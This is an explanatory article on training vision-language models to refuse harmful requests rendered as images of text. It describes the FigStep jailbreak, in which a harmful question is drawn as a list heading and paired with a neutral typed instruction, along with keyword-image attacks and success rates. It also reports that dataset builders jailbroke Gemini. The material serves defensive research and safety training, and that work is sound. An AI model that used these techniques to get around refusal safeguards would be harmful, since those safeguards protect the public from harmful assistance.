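# Training vision-language models to refuse harmful requests shown as images of text

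## How a picture of a request gets past a refusal learned on typed text

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that accepts images as well as text. Developers train most VLMs to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud or malware. In 2023 researchers showed that many VLMs refused such requests when users typed them but answered when users sent pictures of the words. A *typed request* is one that enters the model as text, and a *rendered request* is the same request drawn as an image of text, usually with a short, harmless typed instruction beside it.

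The model must be able to read the picture, because it answers the request shown there. It most likely fails to refuse because of how developers assemble a VLM and what they train at each stage.

### The parts of a VLM

Most VLMs have three parts. An *image encoder* cuts the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. A *connector*, or projector, converts those vectors into the kind of vector that a language model takes as input. The *language model* then processes the image vectors and the typed words together and writes the answer. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the arrangement in compact notation. For an image $x$, the encoder $f_V$ produces patch vectors $V = f_V(x)$, the projector $P$ produces $\tilde V = P(V)$, and the language model receives a single sequence

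$$X = [\tilde v_1, \dots, \tilde v_{N_V}, t_1, \dots, t_{N_T}]$$

in which each $t$ is the vector for one typed token (a word or a piece of a word).

The standard example is LLaVA, an open VLM that Liu, Li and colleagues built in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). It uses a single matrix to connect two existing models, the CLIP image encoder and an open chat model called Vicuna. Its successor, LLaVA-1.5, replaces the matrix with a two-layer network. According to *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024), LLaVA-1.5 pairs a CLIP encoder for images 336 pixels wide with Vicuna 1.5, a fine-tuned Llama 2. The encoder divides each image into patches 14 pixels wide, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 vectors per image. A short typed question is perhaps a dozen tokens, each with a fixed entry in the language model's vocabulary. A picture of that question becomes 576 vectors, and nothing in the design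 requires any of them to resemble the vector for any word in the question.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first stage, they froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the connector on 595,000 captioned pictures, so that the language model could reproduce each caption from the converted vectors. In the second stage, they kept the encoder frozen and trained the connector and the language model together on 158,000 examples of conversations, detailed descriptions and reasoning about everyday photographs. GPT-4 wrote those examples from text alone, using captions and object coordinates. Both stages train the model to give correct, helpful answers about images, but neither includes a step that teaches it when to decline.

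### Where the refusals come from

The language model learns to refuse in an earlier round of training, before anyone attaches an image encoder to it. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat model, describes three steps. Meta first collected adversarial prompts with safe example answers and included them in ordinary fine-tuning. It then trained a separate model to score answers for safety and used the scores to train the chat model, a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Last, it had the chat model answer prompts with a safety reminder in front, then fine-tuned it to give those safer answers without the reminder. Llama 2 takes only text, so all of this training used typed prompts.

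Such training can also cause *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests. A developer who counts only harmful answers will never notice it, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes reducing over-refusal with "borderline" prompts, which closely resemble the adversarial ones but deserve a helpful reply. Meta then tracked both the rate of policy violations and the rate of false refusals. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a similar safety set for its open model, made up of direct attacks, adversarial attacks, and safe prompts that only look risky.

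Early open VLMs were built on language models already trained to refuse harmful requests, and they inherited those refusals. How much of the original model survived depended on the training recipe. MiniGPT4, another open VLM from 2023, trains only the connector, so its language model keeps its safety-trained weights unchanged. LLaVA continues training the language model on harmless material. CogVLM keeps the original weights and adds a second set to each layer for images. None of these recipes includes examples that pair a harmful request in a picture with a refusal. Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) also report in *FigStep* that most of the popular open VLMs were released without a rigorous safety assessment.

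### FigStep

Gong and colleagues devised the FigStep attack to get past refusals learned on typed text. GPT-4 first rewords the harmful question as a list heading. A script draws the heading as black text on a white background, with a few empty numbered items under it. The attacker then sends the picture with a neutral typed instruction to fill in the list. The instruction contains no harmful words, so it doesn't trigger a refusal that depends on harmful typed words. Gong and colleagues also reasoned that a model completing a list step by step would go further than one asked a direct question.

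Their test set, SafeBench, has 500 questions, 50 on each of ten topics that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies forbid. GPT-4 wrote the questions and the researchers reviewed them. They ran FigStep five times per question and counted a success if any of the five answers broke the rules. Because they distrusted automatic judges, they read the answers themselves, about 66,000 across the study. The resulting *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that a model answers.

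| VLM | Language model inside | ASR, typed question | ASR, FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Vicuna 1.5, 7B | 57.4% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Vicuna 1.5, 13B | 45.4% | 88.2% |
| MiniGPT4 | Llama 2 Chat, 7B | 23.8% | 82.6% |
| MiniGPT4 | Vicuna, 7B | 50.6% | 68.0% |
| MiniGPT4 | Vicuna, 13B | 83.4% | 85.2% |
| CogVLM | Vicuna 1.5, 7B | 8.2% | 87.0% |
| Average | | 44.8% | 82.5% |

The three MiniGPT4 rows are the most informative in the table because they share an encoder and a type of connector but differ in the language model. Their typed ASR ranges from 23.8% to 83.4%, so the refusals come from the language model. FigStep removes most of the advantage of a safer language model. The version built on Llama 2, which had by far the most careful safety training of the three, rises to 82.6%, about the same as the least safe version's typed ASR. The least safe version's ASR barely changes,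 since it refused few typed requests to begin with. The 7B Vicuna version reaches only 68.0% because many of its answers were meaningless or invented, not because it was more cautious.

Three of the ten topics in the typed average of 44.8% are tailored legal, financial and medical advice, which the policies forbid but few people would consider as serious as malware. The Llama 2 version of MiniGPT4 answered 67.3% of typed questions on those three topics and 5.1% on the other seven. FigStep raised these rates to 96.0% and 76.9%, so it undid most of the refusal on the topics where typed refusal had worked well.

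### The same words in two forms

FigStep differs from a plain typed question in three ways. The wording changes from a question to a heading, the task changes from answering to filling in a list, and the input changes from text to a picture. The jump from 44.8% to 82.5% combines the effects of all three changes. Isolating the effect of the picture requires *matched pairs*, each consisting of a typed and a rendered version of one request with the same wording. That effect can then be measured as the *refusal gap*, the refusal rate on the typed versions minus the refusal rate on the rendered versions.

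Gong and colleagues came close to this with an ablation, which tests parts of the attack separately. They used 50 of the questions and three models: LLaVA-1.5 with the 13B Vicuna, MiniGPT4 with Llama 2, and CogVLM.

| What the model received | LLaVA | MiniGPT4 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, typed | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| Heading and empty list, typed | 16% | 28% | 0% |
| Heading, empty list and instruction, all typed | 60% | 30% | 0% |
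| Picture of heading and list, no instruction | 4% | 34% | 0% |
| Picture of plain question, typed instruction to answer it | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| Picture of heading and list, typed instruction (FigStep) | 92% | 90% | 82% |

The all-typed version of the attack makes the same request as FigStep but types it out instead of showing it in an image. The instruction differs only by the word or two needed to refer to text or to an image. Showing the request in an image raises ASR from 60% to 92% on LLaVA, from 30% to 90% on MiniGPT4 and from 0% to 82% on CogVLM, and these increases are due to form alone. The test used only 50 questions, but the increases from 30 to 46 successes on LLaVA and from 15 to 45 on MiniGPT4 are too large to be due to chance.

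CogVLM's typed ASR of 0%, which accounts for its 82-point difference, has little to do with refusal. The model handles text without an image badly, and it often answered typed questions by saying that the image gave no such information. Gong and colleagues reasonably counted these replies as safe, since they contained nothing harmful. They also measured perplexity, which is high when a text is unlike ordinary prose. CogVLM's replies to the typed heading and list scored 212, against 8 for MiniGPT4. A model that can follow the rendered version but not the typed one will show a large difference in ASR even if it never refuses. ASR and the refusal rate add up to 100% only if every answer is either harmful or a refusal, and many of CogVLM's answers were neither. The same reservation applies to its 8.2% in the main test. Without CogVLM, the average ASR in that test rises from 52.1% for typed requests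 to 81.6% with FigStep, an increase of 29.5 points, compared with 37.7 in the published averages.

A second matched pair, the plain question typed and the same question drawn as a picture, gave mostly the opposite result. The picture, sent with a typed instruction to answer the question, succeeded less often than the typed question on LLaVA (0% against 32%) and on CogVLM (4% against 10%). It succeeded slightly more often on MiniGPT4 (26% against 18%), but that is 13 questions against 9 and could easily be noise. So drawing a request as an image does not defeat a refusal by itself. Gong and colleagues attribute the low figures to the direct question, which they think triggers the safety training more easily than a list to complete. They may be right, but they don't report how many responses in this condition were refusals, and some of the failures may be answers that didn't address the question.

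FigStep's effect therefore can't be split neatly into a share for wording and task and a share for the picture, because the parts work together. On LLaVA, the whole attack adds 60 points over the plain typed question. If the wording and task change first, they add 28 points, and the picture then adds 32. If the picture comes first, it subtracts 32 points, and the wording and task then add 92. A training set of only plain questions drawn as images would teach LLaVA to refuse something it already did not answer.

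The wording of a FigStep image helps hide a harmful request even without a VLM, because a heading over an empty list looks less alarming than the question it came from. As a possible defence, Gong and colleagues ran a text-recognition tool over the FigStep images and gave the extracted text to Llama 2, which they used as a classifier. The tool read about 89% of the images correctly, but Llama 2 flagged only 40% of the extracted text as harmful, and OpenAI's moderation service flagged 30%.

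### What an image does when it carries nothing

A matched pair of requests is still a flawed comparison if only one has a picture attached, because the picture alone can change how readily a model refuses. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, sent 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless but risky-sounding ones to 17 open VLMs, once as text alone and once with a plain white image. Counting reasoning modes separately, the blank image clearly changed the willingness to refuse in 17 of the 22 settings, making 10 stricter and 7 looser. One version of LLaVA-1.5 refused 61.8% of the harmful requests as text and 29.3% with the blank image. Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model from Alibaba, became stricter, refusing 40.0% of the harmless requests as text and 74.1% with the blank image.

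Their measure comes from signal detection theory and is a useful way to keep harmful and harmless requests in view together. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, $F$ the share of harmless ones, and $z$ the inverse of the normal distribution function. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(z(H) + z(F)\bigr).$$

The first number measures how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests. The second, $c$, is the threshold for refusing, and a lower $c$ means more refusals of both kinds of request. In all 14 settings where the blank image clearly changed the refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests, the two rates moved in the same direction, so the image was mostly shifting the threshold. An ordinary photograph had much the same effect, while neutral text of the same length mostly did not. The shift also appeared when the image came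 after the request. These models process their input from left to right, so a later image cannot change how they encode the request, and the effect must arise later, nearer the decision to answer.

FigStep's all-typed version did not include a blank image, so part of LLaVA's 32 points may come from the mere presence of a picture. Zhang and colleagues found a drop for LLaVA about as large as the whole form effect in the ablation, but they tested a different checkpoint on different requests, so we can't subtract one from the other. A better typed control would include a blank image.

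The content of the image also matters, beyond the mere presence of one. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) tested 313 prompts on five newer models, keeping the harmful instruction identical and varying only the image. On most of the models, neither the bare request nor the request with an unrelated harmless image succeeded often, while FigStep and other attack images raised the attack success rate substantially.

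### Harmful and harmless requests inside the model

To find out why the rendered version works, Gong and colleagues examined vectors inside the three models. They took harmful questions on three topics and had GPT-4 write 50 harmless questions for each topic. They put every question into three formats: plain typed, all-typed list, and FigStep. For each input, they took the vector from the language model's last layer and plotted it in two dimensions using t-SNE, a method for flattening high-dimensional data.

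On LLaVA and MiniGPT4, the harmful and harmless questions formed clearly separate clusters in both typed formats but overlapping clusters in the FigStep format. The neutral instruction that ends every FigStep input is unlikely to explain the overlap by itself, because the all-typed list ends in nearly the same instruction and its clusters stayed apart.

On CogVLM, the questions did not separate in any format, typed or rendered. Gong and colleagues suggest this is because the model's visual and textual parts are tightly coupled. The shorter conference version, *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2025), instead reports that LLaVA and CogVLM behave like MiniGPT4. The longer version treats CogVLM separately and in more detail, and its account fits better with the model's difficulty in following even typed questions.

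Gong and colleagues interpret the plots as showing that the connector aligns pictures with text in meaning but not in safety. In their account, caption training brings the vectors for a picture of words close enough to the language model's own space for the model to recover what the words say, but does not put them where refusal training had its effect. This interpretation fits the training recipe and underlies much of the later work on defences, but the plots are weak evidence for it. t-SNE preserves which points are near neighbours and distorts the rest of the geometry, so two clouds that overlap in a plot may still be separable in the full space. The plots also show only a correlation, since Gong and colleagues did not test whether moving the vectors for rendered text back towards those for typed text would restore refusals.

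A reminder did not reliably restore refusals either. Gong and colleagues added a passage to the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) telling the model to check any text in the image for harm before helping. FigStep's attack success rate, counted by hand, fell from 90% to 80% on MiniGPT4 and from 82% to 64% on CogVLM, but stayed at 92% on LLaVA.

### What an attack success rate depends on

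Changing only the judge can shift these figures by 20 points. Gong and colleagues scored the 50-question results both by hand and with an automatic judge from HarmBench, a benchmark for attacks on language models.

| Input and judge | LLaVA | MiniGPT4 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain typed question, by hand | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| Plain typed question, AI judge | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| FigStep, by hand | 92% | 90% | 82% |
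| FigStep, AI judge | 72% | 72% | 64% |

The share of LLaVA's answers counted as harmful is 92% or 72%, depending on whether human readers or an AI judge scores them. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. For example, LLaVA explained how to draft a contract without a lawyer, which the human readers marked as forbidden legal advice and the AI judge did not. The comparison between typed and rendered input depends much less on the judge than these percentages do. The rise from the plain typed question to FigStep is 60, 72 and 72 points when scored by human readers, and 54, 60 and 56 points when scored by the AI judge. In 2026, Chen and colleagues still found disagreements of roughly 10 points between automatic judges.

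The number of tries matters as much. With a single try, FigStep reached 82% on LLaVA but only about 60% on MiniGPT4 and CogVLM. With three tries, it passed 80% on all three models. If each try on MiniGPT4 were an independent draw at 60%, five tries would succeed on $1 - 0.4^5 \approx 99\%$ of questions. The actual figure was 90%, so each try is more likely to succeed on some questions than on others. Raising the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, from zero to MiniGPT4's default of 1.0 increased its ASR from 58% to 90%.

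Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two ASRs can be compared only if both estimate the same underlying quantity and each measures it validly. Their analogy is an invalid medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Counting a success in any of five tries for one attack but in a single try for another is the same mistake. FigStep's 82.5% comes from human readers and the best of five tries. Chen and colleagues used an automatic judge, with a single try per request when they compared whole attacks and the average of three tries in their main controlled comparisons of images. The two studies' figures are therefore not directly comparable, and a claim that a defence "reduces ASR to 10%" means little without knowing how its developers measured ASR.

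### The gap in newer open models

FigStep's six models date from 2023, and newer ones do much better. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten open VLMs on 472 harmful requests. They presented each request once as typed text and once rendered as an image, accompanied by a neutral typed instruction to list the steps of the activity shown. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused 79.2% of the typed requests and 61.7% of the rendered ones, and this 17.5-point gap was the widest of the ten. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 97.0% and 95.1%. Google's Gemma-4-31B refused more of the rendered requests than the typed ones, 99.5% against 94.5%. Across the ten models, the gap averages about 5 points.

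These conditions are easier than FigStep's. Li and colleagues kept only requests that at least eight of the ten models refused in typed form, and their pictures show the request without an unfinished list. The typed and rendered versions also differ in task. Still, the result shows that refusal can carry over from typed to rendered words. Under the same neutral instruction, all ten models refused rendered text more often than harmful photographs. Li and colleagues infer that the model reads the words in the picture, which triggers the refusal it learned on text. They also conclude that refusal depends mainly on the text of the query and hardly on the image. Zhang and colleagues reject this conclusion, citing their blank-image results. The selection of requests probably explains much of the disagreement, because an image can make almost no difference to a model that already refuses 97% of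 the typed requests. Even in Li and colleagues' data, a blank image raises Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate from 85.6% to 95.6%.

A small refusal gap can also come with more refusals of harmless questions. Li and colleagues paired harmless typed questions with unrelated pictures of harmful text. Qwen3-VL-32B, whose refusal gap was only 0.2 points, refused 54.5% of those questions, compared with 1.1% when it got them without an image.

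## What the safety training sets contain, and how often a request appears as an image

Early open VLMs were trained without data that pairs images with refusals. Researchers began publishing such training sets in 2024. In most of them, the request is typed and the image is a photograph or a meme. Requests shown as images of text appear mainly in test sets, which don't include answers to train on.

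### Three ways words get into a picture

Suppose someone wants to fake a doctor's note. They could type the whole question and attach a photograph of a clinic with a sign. The sign is *incidental text*, because removing it would leave the request unchanged. They could instead draw the words "doctor's note" in the picture and type a question about how to fake the item shown, which makes the phrase a *drawn keyword*. Or they could draw the entire question and type only "Please answer the question in the picture". Only this last case is a rendered request, because the typed text contains nothing harmful.

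*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) used drawn keywords on a large scale. GPT-4 wrote 1,680 questions on 13 topics and picked out the key phrase in each. Each question has three images, 5,040 in all: a picture of the phrase generated by Stable Diffusion, the phrase in black letters on white, and the generated picture above the drawn phrase. The typed question keeps its task and verb but refers to the image in place of the phrase. On the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5, replacing the typed phrase with the drawn one raised the average ASR from 41.0% to 71.5%, while replacing it with the generated picture raised it only to 45.4%.

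An attack can succeed more often when it draws the whole request instead of only a key word. Gong and colleagues compared FigStep, which draws the whole request, with a keyword attack on the Llama 2 version of MiniGPT4. FigStep succeeded on 82% of questions about illegal activity, compared with 28% for the keyword attack, on 38% compared with 18% for hate speech, and on 86% compared with 30% for malware. They credit the difference to drawing a full instruction, but the typed instructions differed too. Trying ten rewordings of the typed part raised the success rates to 100%, 76% and 98% for FigStep and 64%, 42% and 76% for the keyword attack.

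### Where the training images come from

In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) released VLGuard, to their knowledge the first safety training set for VLMs. Its 2,000 training images come from five existing collections: 900 Flickr photographs from a privacy dataset, 500 images from a hateful-meme benchmark, 300 pictures of objects such as weapons and cigarettes, 200 misleading advertisements and 100 political memes. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, classified each image as harmful or safe. It wrote one instruction and a refusal for each harmful image, and two questions for each safe image, a harmless one with an answer and a harmful one with a refusal. Every image therefore supplies one refusal, and the safe images add about 1,000 helpful answers, for a total of roughly 3,000 instruction-response pairs.

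The main text of the paper gives 977 harmful images and 1,023 safe ones, but the appendix gives 1,023 harmful and 977 safe. The appendix's counts for each type of harm add up to 1,023, so the main text probably has the two numbers swapped. The discrepancy matters little, since the total is either 3,023 or 2,977 pairs.

Memes and advertisements make up 800 of VLGuard's 2,000 images, and both usually contain words. Sometimes those words are the only reason to refuse. In one published example, an advertisement promotes a cure for ringing in the ears, and the user types a request for the model to follow its advice. The model has to read the image to recognize the problem, but the request itself is typed. VLGuard very likely contains no requests shown as images of text, because none of the five collections consists of them and no step in the procedure creates them. Training on VLGuard nevertheless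 cut FigStep's success rate on LLaVA-1.5 to zero. Either the refusals generalized to a form of request missing from the training set, or the model learned something cruder about images.

*SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is much larger, with 93,258 training questions. The researchers searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images, for pictures matching 53 narrow categories of harm, and kept 31,894 for training. Google's Gemini wrote an easy question about each picture and then reworked it into a harder question and a harder statement. Gemini normally avoids writing harmful text, so the researchers had to jailbreak it to get the harder versions. An automatic judge rated about half of the questions unsafe. All the questions are typed, and any writing in the pictures is there by chance.

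Newer sets make the harm depend on how the picture and question combine. Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, built the Multi-Image Safety (MIS) set, which has 4,000 training examples. Each has two generated images and a typed instruction that refers to the objects in them. Harmless pictures of a camera and a bedroom, for example, can together suggest secret filming. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) starts from 122,218 everyday photographs in the COCO collection. A large VLM assesses whether a harmful question could be written about each photograph and, if so, writes one and puts it through three checks. Every photograph that passes supplies one refusal example and one harmless example. These sets test reasoning about a scene, which is a different skill from judging a sentence read in a picture.

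### What the models learn to answer

A refusal can be a fixed sentence or an explanation. For VLGuard, GPT-4V was instructed to explain in 100 to 200 words why the request was inappropriate, but the refusals averaged well under 100. Ding and colleagues describe most of them as simple rejections that begin with "I'm sorry". For MIS, they had a large VLM write answers that identify the objects in both images, reason about the risk, and then give a safe reply. *MSR-Align* (2025) provides 1,000 examples with step-by-step reasoning that refers to both the image and a written safety policy.

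SPA-VL gives each question a chosen and a rejected reply instead of a single correct answer. Twelve VLMs wrote the replies, and GPT-4V chose the better of two on harmlessness and helpfulness, judging each pair once in each order. Training then makes the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one. An automatic judge rated 11.7% of the chosen replies unsafe, against 42.2% of the rejected ones, so training sometimes favors a reply that is only less bad than the other.

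*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) introduced BeaverTails-V, a dataset that records preferences for safety and helpfulness separately. On its seven-point safety scale, a bare refusal scores lower than a reply that warns the user and explains the danger. According to *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026), the dataset has about 30,000 training examples and 590 test examples across 20 categories.

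The safety training data for open-weight models (those that anyone can download) is harder to establish. Ding and colleagues could not get the training data for Qwen2-VL or InternVL2.5. Phi-3.5-Vision, a Microsoft model, gave harmful answers to 26.2% of the easier MIS test questions, against around 90% for most open models, but another 26.1% of its answers were irrelevant or incomplete. Ding and colleagues attribute its relatively low rate of harmful answers to an emphasis on multimodal safety training, which could mean training on photographs, rendered requests or both. The training of newer models is also unclear. Qwen3-VL-8B refuses rendered requests almost as often as typed ones, but without its training data an outsider can't tell whether the refusals carried over from text or came from training directly on images of requests.

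### Where rendered requests do appear

FigStep's 500 images all show requests as text, but they come with no target answers because Gong and colleagues made them for testing. In *JailBreakV*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) reused the method in a much bigger test set, JailBreakV-28K. They turned 2,000 harmful questions into two kinds of attack. One kind makes up 20,000 of the 28,000 entries and pairs each of 5,000 typed jailbreak prompts with four images: a blank one, random noise, a photograph and a generated picture. The harmful words in these entries are all typed.

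The other 8,000 entries use FigStep and the three kinds of image from MM-SafetyBench. Applying these four methods to 2,000 questions would give exactly 8,000 entries, and the overall success rates that Luo and colleagues publish are consistent with equal shares. If so, FigStep supplies about 2,000 requests rendered as images, or 7% of the set. A model trained on a random sample of JailBreakV-28K therefore sees mostly typed attacks with an image attached.

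| Set | Size | Purpose | Whole requests drawn as images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard | 2,000 training images | Training and testing | Very likely none |
| SPA-VL | 31,894 training images | Training and testing | None by design |
| MIS | 4,000 training pairs of images | Training and testing | None by design |
| MM-SafetyBench | 5,040 images | Testing | None; 3,360 drawn keywords |
| JailBreakV-28K | 28,000 image–text entries | Testing | About 2,000 |
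| FigStep | 500 images | Testing | 500 |

Later work has focused more on tests than on refusal training. In *Text2VLM*, Downer, Craven and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline that finds the harmful part of a typed test prompt and turns only that part into an image. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) compares prompts shown entirely as images with their typed versions, using a neutral instruction to follow the text in the image. *UniSAFE* (2026) includes some harmful instructions written inside images and others split between the image and the typed text.

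Requests rendered as images also appear in training data for detectors, which flag harmful inputs or outputs without changing the VLM's behaviour. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) uses 2,876 examples made with FigStep to train a detector of unsafe reasoning.

### Making a rendered training example

The drawing is the easy part of making a useful example. Take the doctor's note again.

1. Choose the request and decide how the model should treat it. "How do I fake a doctor's note to get a day off work?" calls for a refusal.
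2. Fix the wording. The typed and rendered versions must form a matched pair. Plain questions alone would not cover FigStep, so the set also needs list headings, each with a typed version that has the same heading and empty items.
3. Draw the text. FigStep uses one bold monospaced font at size 80 on a white square 760 pixels wide. MM-SafetyBench uses size 90 on an image 1,024 pixels wide, whose height grows with the number of lines. A training set should vary the font, size, colours and line breaks, so that no single layout becomes a signal to refuse.
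4. Check that the text is legible. *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (2026) used a separate text-recognition tool to confirm that its hard-to-read images were still readable. If the model can't read the request, training it to refuse teaches it to refuse blurry pictures.
5. Add a neutral typed instruction, such as "Please answer the question in the picture". Harmful and harmless examples should share the same instructions.
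6. Write the target answer. It could be a fixed sentence, or a reply that says forging a note is dishonest and offers to explain how to ask for a real one.

Safety fine-tuning then adjusts the model to make the target answer more probable. For typed input $x_T$, image $x_I$ and a target answer made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, write the loss as

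$$\ell(x_T, x_I, y) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x_T, x_I).$$

The loss depends only on the model's answer, not the reason for it, so any input feature that predicts the right answer can help reduce the loss, even if it has nothing to do with harm. Harmful requests shown as images of text therefore need to be trained alongside three other kinds of example.

| Request | Typed | Rendered |
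|---|---|---|
| How do I fake a doctor's note to get a day off work? | Refuse | Refuse |
| How do I ask for a doctor's note to get a day off work? | Answer | Answer |

With equal numbers of all four versions, half of the typed examples and half of the rendered ones call for a refusal. The model then can't tell from the form of the input whether to refuse, so it has to use the meaning. Leaving out any one version breaks this balance. If the rendered harmless question is missing, every picture of text in the set calls for a refusal, and the model can learn to refuse all pictures of text. If the typed harmful question is missing, every typed example gets an answer, which could weaken the language model's existing refusals. Zong and colleagues found that even ordinary visual training weakens these refusals. If the typed harmless question is missing, every typed example calls for a refusal.

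Other material in the training mix would soften these patterns. But to keep a model from refusing all pictures of text, the harmless pictures need to look like the harmful ones. Thousands of photographs with harmless typed questions would do little to help, because a photograph looks nothing like a page of black letters.

The typed versions should also come with a blank image, because the presence of an image can change how readily a model refuses. Ding and colleagues did something similar when they fine-tuned models on typed safety data, attaching an all-black image to every example. Varying the blank image's colour would stop the model from learning to treat a black rectangle as a cue.

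Researchers have built small sets with most or all of this structure, but for measurement rather than training. One is the set of questions Gong and colleagues used to plot internal vectors. *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* trains a simple classifier on the model's internal vectors for 120 harmful typed texts and 120 harmless counterparts, then tests it on images. *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025) makes harmless versions of FigStep images by changing only the drawn words. The training sets VLGuard, SPA-VL and MIS do not contain all four versions.

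### When the test resembles the training

Chakraborty and colleagues trained on all of FigStep because the set is small, then tested the resulting models on other attacks. That was the right choice, since testing on FigStep would have measured little more than memorisation of the training images and overestimated the defence.

Overlap between training and test data is harder to avoid in JailBreakV-28K. Its 28,000 entries are built on 2,000 questions, an average of 14 per question, and every typed jailbreak prompt appears with four different images. Luo and colleagues also provide a 280-entry test portion, which Chakraborty and colleagues kept out of their training data. But removing only those entries can leave the same prompts in the training data with different images. A clean test requires removing every entry that shares a question with a test entry.

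A shared template can inflate the test result even when the questions are entirely new. Suppose a researcher trains a model on 400 FigStep images and tests it on the other 100. The font, white square, numbered list and typed instruction are the same in both sets, so a model that refuses whenever it sees this layout will get a perfect score. To detect this, the test needs harmless questions in the same layout. If two hypothetical models both refuse 98% of the harmful images, but one refuses 95% of the harmless images and the other refuses 5%, their $d'$ values (a measure of how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests) are 0.4 and 3.7 respectively.

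*SelfGuard* (2026) includes a control of this kind for a detector. One of its tests mixes altered FigStep images with ordinary pictures and questions, so a detector could do well just by recognising drawn text. Another test removes that shortcut by drawing harmless questions in the FigStep style too. It varies the font, size and colour and covers parts of the text in the same way for harmful and harmless questions.

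Test sets made by the same process as the training data have a milder version of the problem. VLGuard's 1,000 test images are separate from its training images, but both sets come from the same five collections, and GPT-4V wrote the questions for both from the same instructions. A good score shows that the model has learned this kind of example. *Compositional Unalignment* goes further: it trains on COCO photographs and tests on a benchmark with its own images. Different images can still cover the same topics. Ding and colleagues seeded MIS with unsafe elements from existing safety benchmarks, then tested their models on several existing benchmarks, so some topics may appear in both the training and test data.

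For a set with all four versions, the safest split is by topic, so that the fake doctor's note, the real one and the pictures of both all go into training or all go into the test. If the typed question is in the training data and its picture is in the test, the model may refuse the picture only because it has already learned to refuse the typed question. That result is still useful for measuring whether refusals carry over from text to images, but it gives no evidence about requests that are new to the model.

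## Fine-tuning on refusals with images: results and shortcuts

The simplest way to use a dataset such as VLGuard is to train a model to reproduce its refusals and helpful answers. In 2024, training on VLGuard cut the success rate of FigStep attacks from above 90% to zero. But in a test published the following year, models trained this way also refused every harmless request shown in the same format.

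### The training objective

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, write safety fine-tuning as a single minimisation over the model's parameters $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta \; \ell_u(\theta; D_u) + \gamma\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r), \qquad \gamma \ge 0.$$

$D_u$ contains unsafe requests and $D_r$ contains harmless ones. In ordinary safety fine-tuning, the loss on each dataset is the negative log-probability of the target answer. The targets are refusals for $D_u$ and helpful replies for $D_r$. The weight $\gamma$ controls how much the harmless examples count. If $\gamma$ is zero, a model that refuses everything does as well on the training objective as one that can tell the two kinds of request apart.

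Zong and colleagues pooled both kinds of example, so the number of each took the place of $\gamma$. They tried two schedules. *Post-hoc fine-tuning* starts from a finished VLM and trains it on VLGuard's roughly 3,000 question-and-answer pairs, combined with 5,000 random examples from the model's original training data. About a quarter of this mixture called for a refusal. Training the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5 this way took less than an hour on two A100 GPUs. *Mixed fine-tuning* adds the safety data to the visual training itself, and VLGuard made up only 0.3% of the data in LLaVA's second stage. Post-hoc fine-tuning takes little compute and works on a model that someone else has trained, while mixed fine-tuning requires the original data and a full training run.

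They also compared full fine-tuning with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the existing weights and trains a small number of added ones.

### Typed refusals after visual training

Before training any refusals, Zong and colleagues measured how ordinary visual training affects a language model's existing refusals. They sent the same typed requests, with no image, to each VLM and to the language model it was built from. One of their test sets, XSTest, has 200 harmful questions and 250 harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock refusal phrase.

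| Model | Harmful questions answered | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5, 7B | 9.5% | 74.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, built on it | 26.5% | 91.2% |
| Vicuna 1.5, 13B | 5.5% | 75.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5, built on it | 10.0% | 85.2% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7B | 3.0% | 68.4% |
| MiniGPT-v2, built on it | 16.5% | 88.8% |

After visual training, the VLMs were readier to answer both harmful and harmless typed questions, but they could still tell the two apart about as well as before. This suggests something milder than Zong and colleagues' conclusion that visual training makes a language model forget its safety training. For the 7B models, $d'$, which measures how well refusals separate harmful from harmless questions, is 1.95 before visual training and 1.98 after it, while the threshold $c$ for refusing rises from −0.33 to 0.36. The 13B models show the same pattern, and MiniGPT-v2 loses only a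 little separation (2.36 to 2.19).

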